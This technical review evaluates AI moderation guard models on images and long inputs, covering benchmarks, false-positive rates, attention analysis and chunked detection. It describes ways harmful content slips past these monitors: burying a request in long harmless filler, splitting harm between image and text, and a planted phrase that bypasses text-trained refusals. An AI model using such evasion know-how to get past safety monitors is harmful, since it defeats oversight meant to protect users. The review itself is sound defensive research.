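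A 6% false-positive rate is high for a product that reads paperwork. If one page in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% of the guard's flags would be correct, even if it caught every harmful page. The guard accepts only one image at a time, so a multi-page document must be checked page by page. If the guard flagged 6% of harmless pages, each independently of the others, a harmless ten-page contract would have a 46% chance of at least one flag.

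### What the other guards add

The 11-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 Vision extended Meta's text guard to prompts that contain an image and to the answers they receive. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first guard model for vision-language moderation. Meta followed it with the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4.

In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard first learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had produced for 123,000 training items. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on harder items, some made by merging the texts and pictures of two existing items. A merged item is labelled harmful if either original was. This trains the guard to find a harmful part in mostly harmless material, but two harmless items are still labelled harmless when merged, even if the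 combination is harmful.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters and uses a similar rule for image-text data, where the combination is unsafe if either the image or the text is. This rule labels the skunk meme "safe" because neither part is unsafe alone. The guard still averages an F1 of 0.84 on multimodal benchmarks, perhaps because most harmful items in them include an image or text that is harmful by itself.

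ProGuard is designed to detect harms that its policy doesn't list. During training, Yu and colleagues removed random categories from the policy and rewarded the model for recognising that none of the remaining ones fitted and suggesting a suitable name. When they removed half the categories in seven test sets, the 7-billion-parameter version detected harms from the missing categories with an F1 of 0.57 to 0.68, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini. It was much worse at naming those categories, averaging at most 33 out of 100 on a measure of similarity to the correct name.

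*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard that checks content against each rule the operator supplies, one at a time. The team tested it on 2,000 items with changed rules. It reached 74% accuracy with full reasoning and 72% without, compared with 65% for a general model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Accuracy was lowest when a new rule made previously acceptable content unsafe, at 57% even with full reasoning. Full reasoning took 7.28 seconds per item, compared with 0.43 for a direct verdict. When the model reasoned only if its first verdict was uncertain, it averaged 0.67 seconds and kept most of the accuracy gain.

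Nemotron and SingGuard can be compared indirectly through VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench. Both teams ran the two Llama Guards on these benchmarks, and the F1 scores they report for each model differ by at most about 0.03. In the table, Nemotron's scores come from Singh and colleagues and the rest from the SingGuard team.

| Model | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 0.34 | 0.51 |
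| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SingGuard 8B | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LLaVAShield 7B | 0.90 | 0.99 |

SingGuard has some advantage here because its developers trained it on the training portions of benchmark families that they also used to evaluate it. Like the meme detectors in the previous section, it may do worse on unfamiliar datasets.

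### A near-perfect score from flagging most things

*LLaVAShield* (2025) introduced a guard for multi-turn conversations that include images. The guard's score of 0.99 on MM-SafetyBench, in the last row of the table, may overstate how well it works, because the set contains only harmful items and a guard that flagged everything would score 1.00.

The SingGuard team's own benchmark has 10,697 harmful images and 29,966 harmless but sensitive ones, such as medical or artistic pictures. The team reports precision and recall, and the false positive rates below are calculated from those figures.

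| Model | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B (general model) | 50% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 53% | 8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 72% | 12% |
| SingGuard 8B | 96% | 15% |
| LLaVAShield 7B | 99% | 68% |

LLaVAShield flagged two thirds of the harmless images. SingGuard caught almost as many of the harmful images with far fewer false positives, though its false positive rate of 15% is still too high for a hospital or an art archive. Ordinary holiday photographs would presumably produce fewer false positives.

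The benchmark also has a set of attacks, including requests whose harmful intent is split between image and text. GuardReasoner-VL caught 37% of them, Llama Guard 4 caught 68%, and SingGuard caught 92%. GuardReasoner-VL did better than Llama Guard 4 on plain images, so a single average is a poor basis for choosing between the two. SingGuard's developers trained it on split attacks like these, which makes its 92% hard to compare with the other results.

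### Reacting to the wording instead of the picture

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards respond to the content of a picture at all. It compared 15 models that accept images, text and audio, eight of them trained as guards. One of these guards comes from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applied the reason-first approach to more kinds of input.

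Two of the tests contain nothing harmful. The first pairs ordinary pictures with stock phrases common in attacks, such as a request for detailed steps to carry out an activity shown in the image. The second replaces the picture with a blank one. The table shows how often a model flagged these inputs and, for comparison, items from SIUO, the benchmark in which image and text are harmful only together.

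| Model | SIUO (harmful) | Harmless picture, suspicious wording | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard 7B | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 37% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B after guard training | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 37% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 73% | 74% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 models | 39% | 46% | 26% |

On average, the models flagged harmless pictures with suspicious wording more often than they flagged harmful combinations of image and text. GuardReasoner-Omni had one of the highest recall scores on SIUO, at 73%, but it flagged the harmless pictures just as often. OmniGuard had very few false positives but missed nearly all the harmful combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, both general models, were best at telling the two groups apart.

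The 26% average for blank pictures comes from a minority of models with very high rates, while six of the 15 flagged none. The two Qwen3-Omni rows are worrying for anyone who trains guards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned that model on their own safety data, which raised its recall on SIUO by 12 points but also raised its false positives by 22 points on suspicious wording and 30 on blank pictures. More than half of their benchmark is attacks, and the model may have learned to flag the typical phrasing of an attack on its own. Fomin found the same kind of shortcut in text classifiers.

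### Why guards are weaker on images than on text

The older image guards were trained mostly on text, and their scores reflect this. Yu and colleagues scored several guards on four kinds of content. The first three columns cover prompts, and the last covers a chatbot's answers to image-text prompts.

| Model | Text | Image and text | Image alone | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
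| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| ProGuard 7B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The five models' F1 scores are within six points of one another on text but range from 0.00 to 0.75 on images alone. These scores are best compared only within the table, because F1 varies with how researchers prepare the data and compute the average. For example, Yu and colleagues report 0.95 for the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat, while Liu, Zhai and colleagues report 0.62.

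Liu, Zhai and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 Vision scored near zero, with an F1 of 0.005 on their own image-only test. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) calls this result "a near-total failure". The model can recognise some images, since the SingGuard team measured 0.83 on pornography but 0.0025 on pictures of weapons. Policy probably explains part of this difference. Llama Guard's categories were written for conversations, and a photograph of a rifle with no message contains no request or instructions. A guard that applies a chat policy could reasonably call it safe, but a weapon-detection benchmark counts that as a miss.

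Yu and colleagues argue that the categories are skewed towards text. Malicious deception, for example, appears mainly in writing, while sexual exposure appears mainly in pictures, so their list includes categories such as graphic injuries and accident scenes. They also balanced the training data, with about 29,000 text items, 30,000 image-text items and 28,000 images. ProGuard's good scores may reflect this balance, but the model was also trained on the same dataset families that supply the image tests, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

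Most developers have far more text than image data for training, because a language model can write a threatening message on request, while harmful pictures are much harder to produce or collect. Shieldstral's training set has 49.6 million text samples and 4.5 million with images, and SingGuard's has 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 with images. To compensate, Shieldstral's developers added ordinary photographs as safe examples and varied the questions they asked about each picture.

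Images can also be crawled from the web. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a dataset of crawled images, each kept only if four vision-language models all agree that it belongs to its harm category. This keeps the labels clean but discards the images that current models find difficult, which are the ones a new guard most needs to learn from.

The law limits the supply of data further. Singh and colleagues note that pictures of real people, copyrighted works and regulated content may be restricted from redistribution, and licensing and privacy concerns kept them from releasing some of their own data. The clearest case is sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in many countries. Nemotron's policy has a category for sexual content involving minors, but a developer can't simply collect pictures for it as they would for violence. Outsiders can't easily check a guard's recall on such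 a category either.

### Few labelled answers to images

Response moderation has even less data. Each labelled example needs a picture, a message, an answer and a judgement of all three, but most image datasets have no messages or answers. Liu, Zhai and colleagues did not test response moderation for images alone because their image benchmark had no answers. Singh and colleagues had models write answers for their training data, but found few public benchmarks with labelled answers.

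The available scores suggest that many guards are worse at judging the assistant's answers than users' messages. On the conversation dataset that came with LLaVAShield, the SingGuard team measured F1 scores of 0.57 on users' messages and 0.23 on the assistant's answers for GuardReasoner-VL, 0.55 and 0.23 for Llama Guard 3 Vision, and 0.99 and 0.90 for SingGuard. An answer such as "yes, that should work" is harmless or dangerous depending on the picture and the question, so a guard that mainly looks for alarming words in the answer will miss the dangerous cases.

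### Commercial moderation services

Operators can also use a cloud provider's image moderation service, which has a fixed set of harm categories. Liu, Zhai and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety in 2025. The table shows F1 scores for prompts.

| Service or model | Image alone | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.44 | 0.63 |
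| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (general model) | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

OpenAI's service did about as well as a small general model that had no guard training. GuardReasoner-VL leads partly because its developers drew its training and test images from the same pool. The results also depend on policy, because the test pool includes hateful memes, political memes and other image sets with their own definitions of harm. A service that supports a category in text may not support it in images, so operators should check which categories it applies to images.

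### Images that a model draws

Some models now generate pictures as well as read them, and a guard that checks only the words of the request may not be enough. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that a model can draw things it can't describe. When they asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce famous film posters from memory, its drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist of details, while its written descriptions of the same posters failed 45%.

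To see what this means for safety, the researchers used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first taught Janus-Pro, an open model that handles both text and images, to associate such pictures with an obscure phrase. They then trained it to refuse requests for the pictures, using only text and leaving out the phrase. Afterwards, the model refused 89% of plainly worded requests but only 24% of those that used the phrase. It could also still draw the pictures when the researchers made it start an image directly.

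The experiment is artificial because the researchers planted the association themselves, and refusal rates varied a lot between the three training runs. But it shows that refusal learned from text may not extend to everything the model can draw. A text guard on the input will also miss the request if it wasn't trained to recognize the phrase. A guard that inspects the finished picture doesn't depend on how the user worded the request, but it has to be good at judging images without text, a task on which Llama Guard 3 Vision scored zero.

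## Why detection falls as inputs get longer

When a user pastes a whole contract, code repository or chat history into a prompt, a guard model has to find the one passage that breaks the policy. Most guards do this badly. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful items in harmless text. On average, the guards they tested caught 73% of the items when the whole input was 256 words long, but only 23% at 32,768 words.

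### A harmful item in Wikipedia text

The test adapts "needle in a haystack", a common exercise in which a language model has to find one fact in a long text. Chen and colleagues took safe and unsafe items, both prompts and responses, from 17 safety benchmarks. For filler they used passages from English Wikipedia, dropping any that at least one guard in a filtering panel flagged. They added filler to each item until the input reached one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words (more than 40,000 tokens), with the item at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the item's original label. Of the benchmark's 30,400 inputs, 17,600 contain an unsafe item.

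The table shows unsafe recall for nine of the 15 configurations. The last column gives the false positive rate at the shortest and longest lengths. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard, and GuardReasoner is the text-only counterpart of GuardReasoner-VL.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
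| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 18.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 3.6% → 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.4% → 1.4% |
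| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |

A good score on short text is a poor guide to how a guard will do on long text. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard score within three points of each other on the shortest inputs and almost 69 points apart on the longest. Llama Guard 4 has already lost more than half its recall by 1,024 words, or about two printed pages. ShieldGemma, which Google trained on sequences of at most about 8,000 tokens, flags nothing in inputs of 16,384 words or more.

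The 15 configurations come from only 13 models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear in strict and loose mode. Counting each model once hardly changes the average fall of 50 points. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, but three configurations recover slightly at the longest lengths. For example, the detection rate of one of NVIDIA's older text guards fell to 17% at 4,096 words and recovered to 25% by 32,768.

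The average false positive rate changed by only about one point because it combines opposite changes. In 11 configurations the rate fell by 3 to 17 points, because those guards flagged fewer inputs, both safe and unsafe. In the other four it rose, which Chen and colleagues attribute to outputs that their software could not read as a verdict. They scored every unreadable output as an error, so it counts as a miss on an unsafe item and a false positive on a safe one. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length were unreadable, which accounts for most of its 43% false positive rate. An operator could block every input that produces an unreadable output, but this would also block a large share of harmless documents.

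### Less harmful text or simply more text

Adding filler to an input makes it longer and also dilutes the harmful item. To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues built 8,800 long inputs without filler, each made up entirely of copies of one unsafe item.

| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe item plus filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 51 points |
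| Copies of the unsafe item | 85.4% | 67.5% | 18 points |

These averages count each model once, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. About a third of the loss occurs without filler, and the rest appears only when filler is added. Recall also falls as the unsafe item makes up less of the input. For prompts, it was 73.7% when the unsafe item made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For responses, it fell from 83.5% to 33.6% between the same two ranges.

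The control probably understates the effect of length, because hundreds of copies give a guard hundreds of chances to detect the harm. Chen and colleagues also ran six of the guards on an existing attack that fills a prompt with harmful example dialogues. Average recall still fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts grew from roughly 4,000 words to nearly 60,000. For one of the six guards, though, most failures on this attack were unreadable outputs.

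The control also can't show how the filler lowers detection. It might crowd out the harmful item or make the whole input look innocent. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, found evidence for the second effect. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. They tested three Llama Guards and two general gpt-oss models with a moderation prompt on 6,795 harmful questions, first with each question alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, mostly from right to wrong, and raised the miss rate by 7.3 points.

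One passage caused most of these changes, and using ten added few for most of the guards. Dilution alone doesn't easily explain this. A 15-word question makes up about 8% of the input with one 170-word passage and less than 1% with ten, so if only its share mattered, the other nine passages should have caused considerably more changes. Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of passages, so dilution may matter more for some guards than for others.

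She and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,569 safe questions that look dangerous. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two thirds of these changes corrected false positives. Harmless encyclopaedic text apparently pushes a guard towards "safe" whether or not the question is harmful. This would also explain why false positives fell in most of the LongGuard configurations.

### From attention to verdict

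Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when a language model processes the current one. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so every added token competes with the rest. Suppose one relevant token scores *C* higher than each of the other *N* − 1 tokens. Its weight is then

*e*^*C* / (*e*^*C* + *N* − 1).

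With *C* = 5, the relevant token gets 37% of the attention among 256 tokens but only 0.45% among 32,768. To keep 37%, its advantage would have to rise to nearly 10. In general, the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the length, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the same explanation for why language models fail to find the right document in a very large collection.

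Chen and colleagues looked for this effect inside six of their guards. They measured how attention at the last token of the input, where the model computes its verdict, was split among the unsafe item, the filler and the fixed template around them. They averaged the results over all attention heads and layers. Between 256 and 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe item fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention on the filler rose. The input grew 128-fold, so the guards still gave the unsafe item far more attention than it would have received if they had spread their attention evenly.

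The next step is the score behind the verdict. Before a model writes a word, it gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. Chen and colleagues define the margin as

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe),

and the guard answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. If these are the only two possible answers, a margin of 2 means an 88% probability of "unsafe" and a margin of −1 means 27%. The average margin on unsafe items shrank in all six guards as the filler grew, and in several of them many items dropped below zero and became misses.

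When copies of the unsafe item filled the input, attention on it rose with length and the margins did not generally decline. The 18-point fall in the control may therefore come mostly from the other guards, such as WildGuard, which produced many unreadable outputs.

The three quantities are also correlated after adjusting for length. Across the 48 combinations of six guards and eight lengths, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. Chen and colleagues say that this is consistent with a causal chain but does not prove one. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 48 independent data points would provide, because each guard contributes eight of them and three of the guards build on the same Llama model. The link between margin and recall also holds almost by definition, since the sign of the margin is the verdict.

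### Changing what the guard can see

Interventions give better evidence of why detection falls. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the six guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe items. When Chen and colleagues masked the filler so that the guard could attend only to the unsafe item and the template, recall rose to 70.2%. This shows that the guards could recognise many of the items they had missed. It doesn't show that they missed them because the filler drew attention away, since the filler may also have made the input look safer, and masking would remove that effect too.

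For comparison, they hid the unsafe item and left an equal amount of filler visible. The guards still flagged 24% of these inputs. Some of the recall on long inputs may therefore come from flags that have little to do with the harmful item.

A second intervention changed attention directly. For each head, the researchers divided the attention per token on the unsafe item by the attention per token on the filler. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each length and selected the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads also stand out in the original language models, and guard training seems to have strengthened them. Multiplying their attention to the unsafe item by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

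Attention in these heads influences the verdict, but increasing it eightfold recovered less than a third as much of the lost detection as masking the filler did. The intervention changed only a twentieth of the heads, and only at the last token, so a broader one might recover more. The remaining loss could also come from the push towards "safe" that She and colleagues observed. Both explanations could be true, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

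### Asking general models to find the harmful sentences

LongGuard requires one verdict on the whole input. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) the harder task of identifying, by number, the harmful sentences in a numbered list. The sentences came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, with extra tests of up to 30,000 tokens for Qwen and Mistral.

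Ghorbanpour and Fraser isolated the effect of dilution by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones. Recall and precision both fell in all three models. The lower prevalence of harmful sentences explains some of the fall in precision, but not the fall in recall. The same pattern in models with no guard training suggests that sensitivity to dilution is a general weakness of language models, not only a side effect of training guards on short text.

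The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at finding them. When judging one sentence at a time, Llama 3 caught 89% of the hate speech but flagged 71% of all the sentences, when only 38% were hateful. Given a long list, it flagged roughly the right number but often chose the wrong sentences. This could be accurate enough for a rough estimate of how toxic a forum is, but not for deciding which posts to remove.

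Recall and precision on harmful sentences kept improving as the share of harmful text rose to 50%. Macro-F1, which also counts performance on harmless sentences, peaked at about 25%, because at higher shares the models began to flag too many harmless sentences.

Explicit abuse was easier to find than implicit abuse, which has no obvious slur or threat. In single sentences, Qwen caught 88.5% of the explicit cases and 68.6% of the implicit ones on the hate speech dataset, and 86.6% and 59.1% on the offensive language dataset. The gap persisted in lists of 1,500 tokens. Benchmarks made up mostly of blatant requests may therefore overstate how well a guard will do on long documents with subtler harm.

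### Where the harmful passage sits

Position also matters, but the studies disagree about which position is best. In LongGuard, guards did better when the item was at either end of a prompt than when it was in between, by an average of 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. For responses, the start was best at every length. At 32,768 words, much of the benefit of the end position disappeared, and recall for items at the end of prompts fell from 55% to 31%.

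Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models detected harmful content best at the beginning of the input, less well in the middle and worst at the end, except that Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They moved a harmful cue through prompts with increasing amounts of filler, and the F1 of several guards dropped sharply when the cue came early in a longer prompt. Most guards read text from left to right, but the guard that Lek and colleagues built uses the words on both sides of a hidden word to reconstruct it. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each help with that reconstruction, and it stayed close to its best F1 wherever the cue appeared.

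The three studies used different tasks, templates and lengths, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Operators can't rely on a rule such as "the end is safe", so they have to test how position affects detection on their own guard with their own template.

The topic of the filler matters less. Chen and colleagues found that recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a subject close to the unsafe item than when it was random Wikipedia passages, perhaps because related text keeps the guard sensitive to the subject. She and colleagues found that related documents changed more verdicts than random ones in most guards that judged responses, but they counted changes in both directions, so the two results are compatible.

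### A detector that was calibrated on short prompts

Guards can also fail on long inputs because their reference examples are short. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined kNNGuard, a detector that needs no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected example prompts and compares each new prompt with them in two separate branches. One branch uses a language model's internal states at the last token, taken from nine layers. The other uses a single vector for the whole prompt, produced by a small text encoder. In each branch, the 13 most similar examples vote on the verdict, and closer examples count for more.

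Ronchetti used prompts from the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset that were already long, with nothing inserted. The table shows AUROC (0.5 is chance) when all the stored examples are short.

| Detector and language model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states, Qwen3.5 4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Internal states, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Both branches, Qwen3.5 4B | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
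| Both branches, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.687 |

He identifies three causes. The most important for harmful prompts seems to be a mismatch in length between the input and the stored examples. A model's internal states shift as the input grows, so those of a long harmless prompt no longer resemble those of a short one. Using longer stored examples for inputs over 256 tokens raised the AUROC on the longest prompts, averaged over the two models, from 0.554 to 0.722 for internal states alone. With both branches together, it rose from 0.721 to 0.886. The operator can therefore partly correct this distribution shift with 100 suitable examples.

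The second cause is truncation, because the text encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. This barely hurt detection on the harmful prompts, and the encoder outperformed the internal states on long inputs. Ronchetti checked pieces from the start, middle and end of these prompts and found them about equally informative, so the harmful topic must run through most of the text. But the encoder would miss a single harmful paragraph on page nine of a document.

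He also tested whether kNNGuard could detect answers that a source passage doesn't support. The passage came first in each input, so truncation removed the question and answer from every input over 1,000 tokens. Fixing the truncation didn't help, because the encoder was near chance on this task even when it received the full input.

The third cause resembles dilution. The internal-state branch compresses thousands of tokens into the state at one position, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on that state. Reading the internal states at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised AUROC on the long harmful prompts further, from 0.722 to 0.828. On the unsupported answers, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, because all but the last reading came before the answer.

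### Could a lower threshold recover the loss?

If scores fall as inputs get longer, an operator could catch the missed items by lowering the threshold for long inputs, but only if the scores of harmless inputs fall too. If harmful and harmless scores instead overlap more, a lower threshold raises recall only by flagging more harmless text.

Qwen3Guard's strict mode works like a lower threshold, so comparing it with loose mode gives a rough test of how much lost recall a lower threshold can recover. In loose mode, the guard had 56.5% recall and a 3.6% false positive rate at 256 words, but only 10.3% recall at 32,768 words. Strict mode raised recall at the longer length to 33.5%, recovering half of the 46 points lost. Its false positive rate there was 4.8%, about one point higher than loose mode's at 256 words. At 16,384 words, strict mode reached 62.8% recall, higher than loose mode's at 256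 words, but with an 8.7% false positive rate.

A length-dependent threshold therefore looks like a worthwhile but partial fix for some guards. The falling false positive rates in most LongGuard configurations also suggest room to lower thresholds. Chen and colleagues report the margins only for unsafe items, so their results don't show how far the harmful and harmless scores overlap in each guard. The overlap is clearer for the internal-state branch of kNNGuard, whose AUROC with Gemma was only 0.52 on the longest prompts, so almost no threshold would be useful.

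The operator would also have to choose the thresholds using labelled long inputs that resemble real traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested thresholds set to cap false positives on one dataset and found that the false positive rate on a second dataset exceeded the cap on average. That study used images with text, but a threshold tuned on harmful items in Wikipedia articles could fail in the same way on contracts or chat logs.

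### Real documents

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards, using real chatbot conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia as filler, to check whether the decline was specific to English Wikipedia. The table shows average unsafe recall.

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
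| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

With English Wikipedia as filler, the same guards' detection rate fell from 78.6% to 28.8%. The decline is clearly general, but its size depends on the filler. Guards missed harmful items most often when the filler was conversations, perhaps because other users' messages resemble a harmful request more than code does. The differences between fillers are imprecise because each figure is based on only about 50 unsafe items.

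All of these inputs are still artificial. Chen and colleagues assume that an item keeps its label wherever they put it, but context can change whether a passage is harmful, as when a court judgment quotes a threat. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) separates web pages that promote self-harm, for example, from those that discuss it. Its benchmark of annotated real pages of different lengths would complement LongGuard well.

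False positive rates are probably higher on real documents too, because Chen and colleagues had to remove every Wikipedia passage that a guard in the filtering panel had flagged to keep the labels clean. A real medical record or crime novel contains many passages that a guard might wrongly flag, and each additional page adds more.

Inserted items also have clear boundaries, while harm in a real document may be spread out. If it runs through the whole text, as in Ronchetti's long prompts, dilution matters much less. Harm can also arise from several passages that are each harmless, like the compositional harm in image-text pairs. LongGuard can't measure recall on such documents, because every unsafe item in it was harmful by itself.

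## Splitting, probing and other ways to check long inputs

Hiding the filler restores much of the detection that guards lose on long inputs, but operators can't do this because they don't know in advance which part is filler. Splitting the input is an easy substitute. A 50-word harmful request makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word document, but it can make up about 20% of one piece if the guard reads the document in 256-word pieces.

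### Chunked detection

Chen and colleagues tested this method, known as chunked detection, on six of their guards. They cut each input into non-overlapping pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, ran the guard on each piece, and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any piece. The method needs no retraining and uses only the guard's verdicts, so it also works with a closed commercial guard.

The best piece size depends on the length of the input. On inputs of 256 words, the guards scored slightly higher without splitting. Average F1 was highest with 128-word pieces for inputs between 1,024 and 16,384 words, and with 256-word pieces at 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the setting by input length. For each guard, they tried every setting on 70% of the LongGuard items and stored the best one for each length, separately for prompts and responses. In use, the guard first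 judges the whole input. An "unsafe" verdict is final, but after a "safe" verdict the guard normally checks the input again with the stored setting.

The table shows averages over the six guards on the remaining LongGuard items and four other tests. Two of those tests contain only attacks, so their scores are recall; the other scores are F1. The last column shows results for a second method, attention-head sharpening, explained below.

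| Test | Guard alone | With splitting | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard items (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Harmful example dialogues (recall) | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Requests hidden in generated text (recall) | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Padded reasoning-model outputs, first set (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Padded reasoning-model outputs, second set (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |

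Splitting raised scores by about 22 points on average, but the gain varied a lot between guards. Two of NVIDIA's older text guards gained 40 points each and Llama Guard 3 gained 26. Qwen3Guard in strict mode gained less than two points and PolyGuard gained nothing, because both already averaged above 80. YuFeng-XGuard gained 23 points, mostly on the example dialogues, where 88% of its original outputs were unreadable. For this guard, splitting mainly fixed a formatting failure.

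A single fixed setting raised the five-test average by 20.4 points. Routing, which chooses the setting by length and content type and keeps the first "unsafe" verdict, added only 1.4 points more. An operator could therefore start with one piece size and skip the routing table.

Chunked detection also takes more compute. On inputs of 256 words, the guard processed 1.4 times as many tokens as it did without chunking, and on inputs of 32,768 words, 2.9 times as many. It reads the whole input once and then all the pieces, each with its own copy of the instructions. The guard can process the pieces in parallel, so the delay doesn't have to grow as much as the token count.

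### How false positives add up

A larger cost is that false positives add up over the pieces, as they did for the ten-page contract that an image guard checked page by page. If the guard wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents with *N* pieces that it flags is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With 128 pieces and a false positive rate of 1% per piece, the guard would wrongly flag 72% of harmless documents. At 0.1% per piece, it would flag 12%. To flag no more than 5%, it would need a rate of about 0.04% per piece, far below the rates of most guards on short text.

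Errors within one document are probably not independent. A guard that wrongly flags one page of a medical record is more likely to wrongly flag the next. At the same average error rate per piece, this clustering leaves fewer documents with any false flag, so 72% is likely too high. But the errors then fall repeatedly on the same kinds of document, which is bad for a hospital or a law firm.

In LongGuard, splitting with routing raised the average false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. On harmless inputs of 32,768 words, the rate grew with the number of pieces, from 35% with 64 pieces to 45% with 128 and 75% with 512.

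These figures understate the problem, because the filler had already passed the panel of guard models that Chen and colleagues used for filtering. The panel judged passages of up to 2,048 characters (roughly 340 words), close to the size of the pieces in the test.

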